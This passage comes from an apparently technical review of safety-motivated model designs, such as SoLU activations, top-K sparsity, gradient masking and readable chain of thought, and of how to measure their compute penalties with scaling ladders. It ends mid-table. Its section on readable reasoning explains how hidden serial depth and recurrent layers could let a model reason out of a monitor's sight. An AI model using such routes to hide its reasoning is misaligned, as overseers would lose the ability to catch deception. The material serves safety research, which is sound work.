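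The team at Anthropic then added a LayerNorm step directly after SoLU, and the performance penalty disappeared. From 10 million to 50 billion parameters, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Safety-motivated designs are rarely tested over such a wide range of sizes, and there was no trend toward a larger penalty at scale.

Human evaluators looked at 60 neurons per model, without knowing which model each came from, and judged whether a single rule explained each neuron's strongest responses.

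| Model size | Ordinary neurons judged interpretable | SoLU neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons from each model, the nine-point difference at the largest size is about one standard error, so it is consistent with no benefit. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons might represent ideas too sophisticated for evaluators to recognise in the one or two minutes they spent on each. A team that had stopped at 40 layers would have reported a gain in interpretability with no loss of performance.

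Elhage and colleagues also found a likely reason why LayerNorm restored performance. When a concept is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks the whole pattern, but LayerNorm scales small patterns back up. The rest of the network can still use the concept, while anyone who looks at the neurons sees almost nothing. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm its weaker responses included many unrelated words. They warn that this could create a false sense of having understood all the features.

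They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability. The measure covers only a neuron's strongest responses, so a design that concentrates those responses can score well without making the neuron's behaviour clear in general.

These results suggest that the original performance penalty came from preventing superposition, and that LayerNorm removed the penalty by allowing superposition again. The remainder term in Madsen and colleagues' concept module provides a similar way around the constraint and also reduces the performance loss. When a safety-motivated constraint barely reduces performance, it is worth checking whether the model is bypassing it.

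Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, closed this escape route by setting all but the K most active neurons in a layer to exactly zero. They trained 35 five-layer models on simple children's stories, varying K and the width of the feed-forward layer. Let M be the number of feed-forward neurons divided by the length of the token vector. The validation loss followed

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

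By this formula, cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires a feed-forward layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that large models might be interpretable without performing worse.

The comparison with a dense model looks less favourable. The main sparse model, with M = 32 and K = 8, only matched the loss of a dense model with M = 4, although its feed-forward layer was eight times as wide. Including attention weights, each layer has about 5.7 times as many parameters. Software that skips the output weights of inactive neurons could reduce the arithmetic to about three times the dense model's, but the model still has to compute every neuron's input to find the eight strongest.

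The benefit was large at this size. For each of 100 neurons, a language model wrote a description and used it to guess which passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss, where chance is 50%. The test sampled active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron responded, so it also favours strong responses, though less than the 2022 test did. All 35 models had the same depth and a vector length of 256, so the experiment measures the drop in performance and the benefit at one small scale and provides no evidence on how either changes with scale.

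### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Other constraints limit where a model stores information. If everything a model learns about dangerous biology sits in a known set of weights, a developer can delete those weights before release. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced a general method for confining information this way in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Training normally sends a correction signal, the gradient, to every weight. Gradient routing blocks parts of that signal depending on the text, so that selected data change only the weights the developer chooses.

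Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They tested it by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia:

1. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in every layer for biology.
2. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed.
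3. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to work without them.
4. On the remaining articles, training proceeded normally.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

Another option is to filter biology out of the training text, but filters miss some biology articles, and a model learns as much from those as it would have without filtering. With masking, the model already tends to use the reserved weights for biology, so even an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those weights.

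Shilov and colleagues express the cost as a compute penalty, though they define it differently from the ratio used so far. They trained unfiltered models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters and fitted a curve, loss = αC^(−β), for each subject area. They then read off the compute C* at which an ordinary model would reach the masked model's final loss, and reported

$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C^{*}}{C}$$

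where C is the compute the masked model actually used. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model would need 5% less compute, which is a ratio of about 1.05. A penalty of 38% is a ratio of about 1.6, and 99% is a ratio of about 100.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | −15% | 67% | 96% |
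| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |

Higher figures are better in the last column. For most users, the penalty from masking is the 5% on general knowledge, which the paper gives elsewhere as 6%. The filtered models have negative penalties because they spent the same compute on fewer subjects and so saw more general text. For a developer who would otherwise filter out biology, the relevant comparison is therefore with the filtered model, and the masked model needs about 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss on general knowledge.

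Any successful method would cause part of the 38% penalty, because biology helps with medicine and chemistry. Even the narrow filter has a 7% penalty in those subjects. The masked model still retained more knowledge of them than the broad filter did, and it had the highest biology loss of the three.

Removal was also fairly durable. When Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on biology, the masked model needed about 92 million tokens to match an unfiltered model, the same as the broadly filtered model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only about 13 million.

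The performance penalty depended heavily on the implementation. When Shilov and colleagues tried the gradient routing variant that Cloud and colleagues had used, its final loss was roughly that of a narrowly filtered model a fifth of the way through training, which suggests that the variant needs about five times as much training to reach the same loss. It blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which disturbs learning in other weights. Selective masking instead computes the full gradients and discards the unwanted updates at the end.

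Masking could also produce two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted biologists and a reduced one for everyone else. With the settings above, the complete model was poor at biology, with an 85% penalty before any weights were deleted. Looser masking reduced that penalty to 30% and still left an 88% penalty after deletion, so there is a tradeoff between preserving biology knowledge in the complete model and removing it from the reduced one.

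Only the benefit has a measured trend with model size. Shilov and colleagues trained models of 8 to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the models' knowledge of Spanish. To measure leakage, they estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to learn as much as the masked model still knew after deletion, and divided that by the amount of unlabelled Spanish text the masked model had seen. In one case the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and retained what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Leakage fell steadily as models grew, and in the largest it stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

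This trend could be encouraging, because larger models might otherwise learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through a filter. But the number of reserved neurons stayed fixed while the models grew, so size alone may not explain the trend. The general-knowledge penalty was measured at only one model size, with well under 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, less than a millionth of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, so it is unknown whether the 5% would grow, shrink or stay the same at larger scales. The researchers acknowledge that their models were too small to test for dangerous capabilities, so they used loss on biology articles instead.

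### Keeping reasoning in readable text

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check that text for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, defends this safeguard as useful but fragile. Part of its argument is based on the transformer's architecture.

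A transformer can do only a limited amount of sequential work without writing anything down. Attention carries vectors from earlier tokens to later ones without turning them into words, but each transfer also moves the information up a layer, so a hidden chain of dependent steps must end at the top layer. If a problem needed 1,000 such steps at one layer each, M2, which has 62 layers, could finish only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Text also carries little information per token, at most 15 bits for a choice among 32,000 possible tokens, whereas each vector in M2 has 3,072 numbers.

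This argument covers only problems that need long chains of reasoning. A model could misbehave in simple ways without writing anything revealing, and what it does write may not reflect its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also warn that further training could make the text less readable, and that architectures which reason in vectors instead of words could remove the need to write reasoning down. They recommend that developers consider the effect on monitoring when they choose an architecture.

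Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantified the architectural argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without a readable intermediate step. They calculated upper limits for Google's open Gemma 3 models and released a tool that does the same for other networks. Their results suggest that mixture-of-experts models have lower depth than dense models. The measure describes what an architecture permits, which may be more than a model uses.

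A cap on this depth is more precise than a ban on looping. Schwethelm and colleagues' looped models executed the same 20 layers per token as their baseline, so reusing the weights gave them no extra room for hidden reasoning. In the *SMELT* example, the looped model executed 18 layers and the baseline executed 12. A cap at the baseline's depth would rule out that design and its savings in compute. A model that loops many times poses a larger risk. Huginn would execute 132 layers if it ran its loop 32 times.

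Developers who adopt recurrent layers to save compute could easily overlook a related problem. These layers pass a memory from token to token within the same layer, so a hidden chain of steps can continue along the text without moving up through the layers. On Merrill and colleagues' state-tracking task, for example, a suitable recurrent layer could track in its memory a long series of swaps that a transformer would probably have to write down in part. In the simplest recurrent layers, each update is linear in the memory, so many updates can be combined in parallel and the effective chain is much shorter than the text. But the chain can still lengthen as the text does, and a strict limit on hidden reasoning might have to exclude some of the hybrids that Moonshot and others already use.

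The gain that developers give up under such a limit may grow with scale for mixtures of experts, as the saving from looping did in *SMELT*, but would be small for dense models.

No one has measured the benefit in a comparable way. Korbak and colleagues make an argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate limits for existing models. A direct test would train models that differ only in their hidden depth, give them the same opportunities to misbehave, and count how often a monitor that reads their reasoning catches them. The problems would have to be hard enough that the shallower model needs to write down its steps, so even the smallest useful test would be much larger than most experiments with sparse weights or masked gradients.

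## Why comparisons between small models mislead

Small experiments can also be wrong about the constraints they test. Researchers may tune one design better than the other, mistake random variation for a real difference, fit a curve to data that do not determine its constants, or report an average score that hides a constraint's damage to one ability. Several of these errors change with model size, so they can make the penalty seem to shrink or grow when it does not.

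### Unequal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size (how much text the model processes between updates) and the warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises from near zero). Their best values depend on the model's design and size. Many laboratories have refined the transformer's settings since 2017. A new design that uses those settings will usually perform below its best, and the shortfall looks like harm from the constraint.

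The bias reverses, favoring the new design, when inventors tune their own design and take the baseline's score from elsewhere. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, trained 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each at its two or three best learning rates. The plain 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher, on an average of ten benchmarks, than the baseline Nvidia had reported for the same data and size. The architectural change under test added 0.8 points to a similar average. Measured against Nvidia's published score, that gain would have looked about four times as large.

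The damage from poor tuning also varies with scale. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found that better settings lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats in the smallest runs but hardly at all in the largest. A badly tuned design would therefore start far behind a well-tuned baseline and then catch up, which a researcher could mistake for a penalty that shrinks with scale. Using one learning rate for every size can have the opposite effect. In *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), the best learning rate was 0.004 at 12 million parameters and 0.001 at 1 billion, so a design that kept the small model's rate would fall further behind as it grew.

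### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A full search over settings takes too much compute to repeat at the largest sizes. Maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a set of rules for reusing a small model's settings in a wider one. It corrects for the larger effect that the same learning rate has in a wider model. A neuron adds up inputs from all d numbers in a token's vector. Common optimisers move each weight by roughly the learning rate, and the d small moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, so one update changes the neuron's output by an amount proportional to d. A learning rate that suits a width of 1,000 is therefore about eight times too high at 8,000.

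The rules divide the learning rate of these weights by the width and rescale the starting weights, attention scores and output scores, so that activations and updates keep the same typical size in a wider model. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced this kind of transfer, reports that the best learning rate at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

Learning rates transfer less reliably when something other than width changes. *u-μP* (2024) reports that the best learning rate drifted slightly with batch size and training length, and more with depth. It recommends test models that differ from the target mainly in width. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to every change named in its title, but reports that learning rates found at too small a scale do not remain the best. According to *How to Set the Learning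 Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the benefit of transfer appears mainly early in training, and longer runs also need changes to weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

A constraint can invalidate the baseline's rules for setting step sizes. If a weight-sparse layer connects each neuron to one in a thousand inputs, each update sums a thousandth as many weight changes, so those rules make the steps far too small. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) provides separate rules for sparse training.

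These rules transfer a good setting to a larger model, but each design still needs its own search at the small size to find that setting. Schwethelm and colleagues ran this search for their looped models and the baseline. Using one learning rate for every design raised each design's loss by less than 0.005 nats, while the loss gaps between the looped models and the baseline were 0.03 to 0.12 nats, so the learning rate cannot explain most of the penalty for looping.

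### Differences that chance can produce

Two training runs of the same design give different results because the starting weights are random and the training text is shuffled. A number called the seed fixes both. Allen-Zhu's earlier *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025) measured the effect on models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale in academic work. Changing the seed moved scores by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and 9 on FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents. The swings were about as large when only the starting weights changed. Papers at this scale often report gains of about 2 points, which is less than the largest of these swings on each test.

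Averaging over seeds takes many runs. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between single runs of two designs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Detecting a true difference of 1 point takes 18 runs of each design, even at the loose standard of two standard errors.

Noise of this size hid a real improvement. Part 4.1 introduced Canon layers, which add to each token's vector a weighted mixture of that vector and those of the three tokens before it. On real text, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. Part 4.2 repeated the comparison with 1 to 2 trillion tokens, and the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best plain one in all four combinations of size and text. At 8 billion parameters, the Canon model needed 28% fewer tokens to reach the plain model's final MMLU score. A plain transformer is a Canon transformer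 with a restriction on how neighbouring tokens can mix, so the restricted model needed about 1.4 times as much text to reach the same score, a penalty the academic-scale test had missed. Allen-Zhu cannot say whether the extra text or its better quality made the difference visible.

An 8-billion-parameter run cost about $100,000, so the study varied the learning rate instead of repeating seeds. It trained both models in each pair on the same text in the same order, and it compared whole learning curves because a model's MMLU score could move by 2 or 3 points from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) to the next. Loss is much steadier than benchmark scores, but the differences in loss are also small. With the FineWeb constants, a 10% compute penalty corresponds to a loss gap of 0.010 nats at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.003 nats at a thousand times that compute.

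Noise can make a constraint seem less harmful to performance than it is, in two ways. Researchers may treat a difference too small to detect as zero. They may also try many variants and keep the best. If ten variants are equally good and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will on average be 2.3 points above the true value.

A test that is too hard hides differences between models. Part 4.2 gave models three people's birth years, told them who else was born in the same year as each person, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. No design reliably beat guessing, even at 8 billion parameters, so the test could not rank them. To avoid this, Part 4.1 trains models of under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links through a list. These tests predicted that simple linear attention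 with Canon layers would match Gated DeltaNet, and the two were within 0.3 points of each other on a 13-benchmark average at every size up to 8 billion parameters. However, artificial tasks can reveal only the weaknesses that researchers think to test for, and the same person designed these tasks and the layers.

### Fits that agree on the data and diverge beyond it

Over a limited range, a scaling law with a low irreducible loss and a small exponent can look almost the same as one with a higher irreducible loss and a larger exponent. The table compares two invented curves of the form E + K(C/10¹⁹)^(−γ). Curve A has E = 1.80, K = 1 and γ = 0.18. Curve B has E = 1.65, K = 1.158 and γ = 0.156.

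| Training compute | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.314 | 3.309 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.800 | 2.808 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.461 | 2.459 |
| 10²² FLOP | 2.088 | 2.044 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.883 | 1.784 |

Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, the curves differ by at most 0.01 nats, about the typical error of a good fit. At 10²⁵ FLOP, curve B predicts a lower loss than curve A reaches at any budget. If a researcher fitted something like curve A to a constrained design and curve B to its baseline, the compute penalty would seem to grow without limit, even though the measurements were practically identical.

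Real fits show the same ambiguity. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted each looped design separately, the model-size exponent ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 and the irreducible loss from 1.56 to 1.69. Every fit explained more than 99.7% of the variation in loss, but most of that variation came from the compute budget, and the designs differed by only about 0.1 nats. Schwethelm and colleagues therefore compared each design's best loss at each budget instead of the fitted constants.

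*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the irreducible loss the hardest constant to estimate, because only large models trained on a lot of text come close to it. *Skaling* (2026) avoids this problem at first by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels out the irreducible loss. On one public collection of runs, this cut the Chinchilla law's error far outside the fitted range from 2.46% to 0.79%.

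The choice of runs matters as much as the fitting method. If model size and the amount of training text always grow in the same proportion, a fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same law to two sets of runs and got 4.26 million for one constant from one set and 239 from the other. Li and colleagues found that the choice of runs can even determine the estimated optimal number of tokens per parameter. When they fitted only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the estimated optimum was below 18 at budgets above 10²² FLOP, and when they fitted only models with at least 22, it was above 22.

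The fitted constants can also depend on the starting guess, because fitting programs improve that guess step by step and can stop at a poor solution. When Li and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla data starting from Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, they got nearly the same constants back. A search from 4,500 starting points found a different law that fitted better. Readers usually cannot check for such problems. Of the 51 scaling papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 28 describe their curve-fitting method and 17 provide the scores or checkpoints.

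A scaling law can be useful for predicting losses even when its constants are uncertain. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) found that the five-constant Chinchilla law predicted losses better than a simple power law, even when the fit did not recover the constants that had generated the data. But showing that a constraint changes the exponent takes stronger evidence than a good fit, because the exponent is one of these constants.

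### How a small-scale error set the wrong recipe

Kaplan and colleagues published the first influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models, with the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.88. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and corrected one feature of the method at a time.

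| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent for model size | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of the 2020 method) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup in small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the batch size and learning rate for each model size, without lowering the rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

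Most of the discrepancy came from faults that mainly affected small models. The last layer, which scores every possible next token, accounts for most of the arithmetic in a tiny model but little in a large one. Leaving this layer out of the compute count made tiny models seem to need much less compute than they did. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the ideal training run for some of the smallest. The batch size was so large that small models received only a few hundred updates. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected, mattered little.

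Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches were too large for small models, and correcting for this lowered the exponent to 0.73. Even so, for the compute used to train Chinchilla, their formula gives about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, about 11 times Chinchilla's parameters and a twelfth of its text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes are about equally efficient at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but that at 2023 budgets the Kaplan recipe needs 3.7 times as much compute.

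These faults can distort a comparison between architectures when they affect one design more than the other. For example, the best looped models in Schwethelm and colleagues' sweep were wider than the baseline and trained on less text, so a fixed warmup would take up a larger share of their training and make looping look worse in small models.

### Averages that hide a growing gap

Even an accurate loss curve can hide changes in particular abilities. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 transformers at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, 85 on each of three text collections. They divided the error on one kind of test text by the error on another and fitted the ratio as a power of compute:

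$$\frac{\text{error}_1(C)}{\text{error}_2(C)} = g\,C^{\,\beta_2-\beta_1}$$

Here g sets the initial gap, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two errors fall. The gap closes with scale if the exponent is negative and widens if it is positive. They interpret the direction only when it is statistically significant.

The gaps between subjects on MMLU narrowed with scale. On one text collection, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and mathematics questions at 10¹⁸ FLOP and within 5% at 10²⁰. Varieties of English did not converge in the same way. Relative to American English, Canadian English gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, while Sri Lankan English lost 0.5 to 0.9. In one collection, Singaporean English began behind Nigerian English and overtook it at 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a comparison limited to lower compute would have misidentified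 which was weaker at larger scale.

The same formula can compare a constrained model with its baseline on one ability at a time. The overall loss gap averages over all tokens, so it can stay flat while the gap on a rare kind of token grows. Suppose 0.5% of tokens depend on distant text. In a small model, the constraint adds 0.5 nats of loss on those tokens and 0.020 on the rest, for an average of 0.022. In a large model, it adds 2 nats on those tokens and 0.0125 on the rest. The average is still 0.022, but the gap on tokens that depend on distant text has quadrupled.

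Part 4.2 has a measured example. The table compares plain transformers with models that replace all attention with an improved form of Gated DeltaNet. BabiLong tests whether a model can combine facts scattered through long passages.

| Parameters | 13 standard benchmarks, transformer | 13 standard benchmarks, recurrent | BabiLong, transformer | BabiLong, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
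| 3 billion | 62.3 | 63.7 | 42.4 | 40.7 |
| 8 billion | 66.9 | 68.0 | 51.3 | 42.7 |

On the standard benchmarks, the recurrent model leads at every size. On BabiLong, its lead of 1.6 points becomes a deficit of 8.6 as the models grow. Part of that reversal may come from training, because the recurrent models trained on passages of 16,384 tokens at the smallest size but only 4,096 at the largest. BabiLong is also noisy. However, at 8 billion parameters, where the recurrent models and transformers trained on passages of the same length, every recurrent model also did worse than the transformers at recalling a birth year from a text with only 500 unrelated tokens.

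### Errors that hide a penalty and errors that exaggerate it

| Error | Effect on the measured penalty | Likely false trend |
|---|---|---|
| The new design borrows the baseline's settings | Too high | Shrinks with scale |
| The baseline is poorly tuned | Too low | Grows with scale |
| Every model trains on the same amount of text, as in the 2022 forecast for mixtures of experts | Too high for designs that need more text | Grows with scale |
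| A module of fixed size dominates the smallest models | Too high | Shrinks with scale |
| Researchers keep the best of many noisy variants | Too low | Grows when they retest the winner |
| The test is too easy or too hard, as in MiniMax's early checks | Close to zero | Appears suddenly in larger models |
| The average covers few tokens that need the restricted ability | Too low | Flat while the specific gap grows |
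| Runs end before an instability develops | Too low | Jumps in a long run |

A weakly identified fit can either hide or exaggerate a performance penalty. Developers who want to adopt a constraint are more likely to underestimate the penalty, because they tune their own design most carefully and stop looking once it matches the baseline. Outsiders who try the design in their own training recipe are more likely to overestimate it.

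Two errors can also cancel. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 method, the long warmup and large batches made small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. The resulting curve of best loss against compute nearly matched the fully corrected one, but the method still led to the wrong choice of model sizes.

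## How to test a safety-motivated design before a frontier run

Errors from tuning, noise and curve fitting do the most harm when researchers choose the rules of a comparison after seeing its results. The procedure below sets the rules in advance. It uses a scaling ladder like Moonshot's, in which each rung is a level of compute.

1. State the safety benefit that the design should deliver, how to measure it, and the largest acceptable compute penalty.
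2. Tune the constrained design and the baseline with the same number of trial runs.
3. Train both designs at several sizes on the lower rungs, and measure the benefit and the penalty on the same models.
4. Fit several cost curves to the penalties, and forecast the penalty on the next rung from each.
5. Record the forecasts, then train the next rung.
6. Stop if the measured penalty falls outside the forecasts by more than chance allows, and find out why before spending more.
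7. Continue until every curve that fits the data leads to the same decision, or until the test budget runs out.

### Deciding on the limits first

A limit on the penalty is easiest to choose as a delay. If the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, a penalty of 1.10 sets a developer back by about 25 days and a penalty of 1.32 by about 72. A developer that would accept 25 days should write down 1.10 as its limit before the first run, because a team that has spent a year on a design may otherwise see a penalty of 1.25 and decide it is reasonable.

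Developers already use ladders, but with a different rule for adopting changes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a ladder for Beam, a mixture of experts with 23.4 billion active parameters. The team adopted a change only if it reliably raised compute efficiency (the reciprocal of the compute penalty) from rung to rung without hurting stability or downstream test scores. It ignored efficiency changes below 5%, which could come from random variation. Most safety-motivated designs would fail this rule because they aren't meant to raise efficiency.

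A safety test instead has to show that the penalty is below the limit, which takes more precision than looking for a gain. Failing to detect a penalty is not enough. If the standard error is 5%, a design with a measured penalty of 1.00 (no penalty) has an upper bound of about 1.10 at two standard errors, so it would only just pass.

The benefit needs a numerical target too. For a concept module, researchers could plant faults in the models and count how many an auditor finds with and without the readable concepts. They might require the concepts to raise the share found from 40% to at least 60%. With about 50 planted faults per model, that 20-point difference would be two standard errors from zero.

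Researchers should repeat this measurement on every rung, because the benefit can fade while the penalty stays low. That may have happened to Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models at 50 billion parameters. Measuring the benefit and the penalty on the same runs is practical. Madsen and colleagues did so with four interpretability measures, and Held and colleagues ran Anthropic's AI risk evaluations on their scaling suite to study how risky tendencies emerge during pretraining.

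### Making the pairs comparable

Tuning both designs equally takes little compute if the tuning runs are smaller than the lowest rung of the ladder. For example, if the final run will use 10²⁵ FLOP and the lowest rung 10²¹, each tuning run could use 10²⁰. Trying 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for five sizes of each design would then take 160 runs and 0.16% of the final run's compute.

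Researchers then have to extrapolate the settings to larger models. Reflection AI estimates the best peak learning rate with a formula based on the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the batch size. It took the exponents for tokens and batch size from earlier work and fitted the rest to sweeps on its smaller models. A constrained design needs its own fit, because its best settings may not change with size in the same way.

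The rungs should resemble the final run in more than size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of eight models with 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Most of the company's architecture tests use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but its main runs typically use 500 to 1,000. A test at the lower ratio could miss a penalty that grows with tokens per parameter, as the damage from rounding weights does. At least one pair should therefore train at the final ratio.

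A ladder also needs to account for repeated text. Beam went through its code data 2.3 times on average, whereas a small model drawing on the same collection would train on each text at most once. Reflection AI shrinks the collection in proportion to each rung's training tokens, so that every model repeats its text about as often as the final one. Without this step, a ladder could give misleading results for a constraint that changes how much a model gains from repeated text.

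The models on the lowest rung can't be too small, because Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters. The lowest rung in this example, 10²¹ FLOP, could train a model of that size on up to about 670 tokens per parameter, which is just enough for most recipes.

Researchers can check the ladder's sensitivity by including a design with a known weakness. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, uses a small experimental setting only if it reproduces the published ranking of existing methods. A ladder could include a sliding-window hybrid like the one MiniMax tested, which matched full attention on documents of 32,000 tokens but fell behind at 128,000. If the tests miss that deficit, a clean result for the new design is weak evidence that it has no similar problem.

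### How well ladders forecast larger runs

Forecasting a large run from small ones is an established practice. Lockwood notes that scaling experiments with 0.1% of GPT-4's compute predicted its performance. The AI researcher Sam Bowman wrote that such forecasts let teams propose training projects costing many millions of dollars "with reasonable confidence" of success (quoted in Willison, 2023).

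Forecast errors have been published for more recent ladders. The most accurate forecast in the table below comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one model in its Delphi suite, reports that the team registered its forecast for a 10²³ FLOP run in advance. *Universal scaling law* (2026) forecast the loss of Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 from the company's ladder.

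| Model forecast | Extrapolation in compute | Error in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs by Wang and colleagues | Up to about 10-fold | Within 0.5% |
| MAI-Base-2 | About 130-fold | Within 0.3% |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | About 240-fold | 0.3% |
| Steerling-8B | About 250-fold | 4% |
| Marin's largest Delphi model | About 300-fold | Within 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | About 1,100-fold | 1.7% |

The MAI-Base-2 forecast was easier to make because its fit included three checkpoints from the large run itself, all from before 23% of training. As a safeguard, a developer could compare the early checkpoints of a frontier run with the forecast and, if they fall short, abandon the run before using a quarter of its compute.

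Even the smallest of these forecast errors could hide a small penalty. With the FineWeb constants, 0.2% of the loss at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to about 13% of the compute, so a constrained model could match its forecast to within 0.2% and still need 10% more compute than its baseline. Training the constrained model and its baseline as a pair solves much of this problem, because errors from the text, the learning-rate schedule or the shape of the loss curve mostly affect both models and cancel when the two are compared.

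A run can also do better than its forecast. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project registered a loss of 2.252 for a mixture of experts with 16 billion active parameters, and that the run achieved a lower loss. A better-than-forecast result on a ladder should still trigger an investigation, because it means that the fitted law is wrong for at least one design, and the next error could be in the other direction.

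### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and has set the limit at 1.10. It trains five sizes of each design on the lower two rungs, which is enough to find each design's best size, and one model of each design on the top rung. The penalties in this example are invented, and the loss gaps are calculated from them and the FineWeb constants.

| Share of final compute | Compute per run | Runs, both designs | Total share of final compute | Measured penalty | Loss gap (nats) |
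|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 10²¹ FLOP | 10 | 0.1% | 1.30 | 0.020 |
| 1/1,000 | 10²² FLOP | 10 | 1% | 1.22 | 0.010 |
| 1/100 | 10²³ FLOP | 2 | 2% | 1.15 | 0.005 |

The whole ladder takes 3.1% of the final run's compute. The natural logarithm of the penalty falls by about 0.061 with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending a straight line through the three logarithms gives a penalty of 1.017 at 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a delay of about four days.

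An error of 0.05 per tenfold step in the slope of that line would shift the forecast by 0.10 over the two steps from the top rung to the final run. The forecast could then be anywhere from 0.92 to 1.12, which includes the limit of 1.10. An error of that size is realistic. If each measured penalty has an independent error of 5%, the forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP has a standard error of about 11% and a two-standard-error range of 0.82 to 1.27.

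The top rung is the most informative and probably the least precise. Its loss gap is only 0.005 nats, and repeated runs in Schwethelm and colleagues' sweep of looped models differed by a few thousandths of a nat. An error of 0.003 nats would move the measured penalty from 1.15 to 1.05 or 1.26. Training the top pair twice more with different seeds would reduce the error by a factor of about 1.7, but it would raise the ladder's total compute to 7.1% of the final run's. A developer can remove some of the noise without extra runs by training both models on the same text in the same order and comparing their whole loss curves, as Allen-Zhu did.

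The straight line is also only one possible curve, so the next table shows four curves fitted to the same measurements. The two-rung forecasts use only the measurements at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP.

| Cost curve | Two-rung forecast for 10²³ FLOP | Largest miss after fitting all three rungs | Forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
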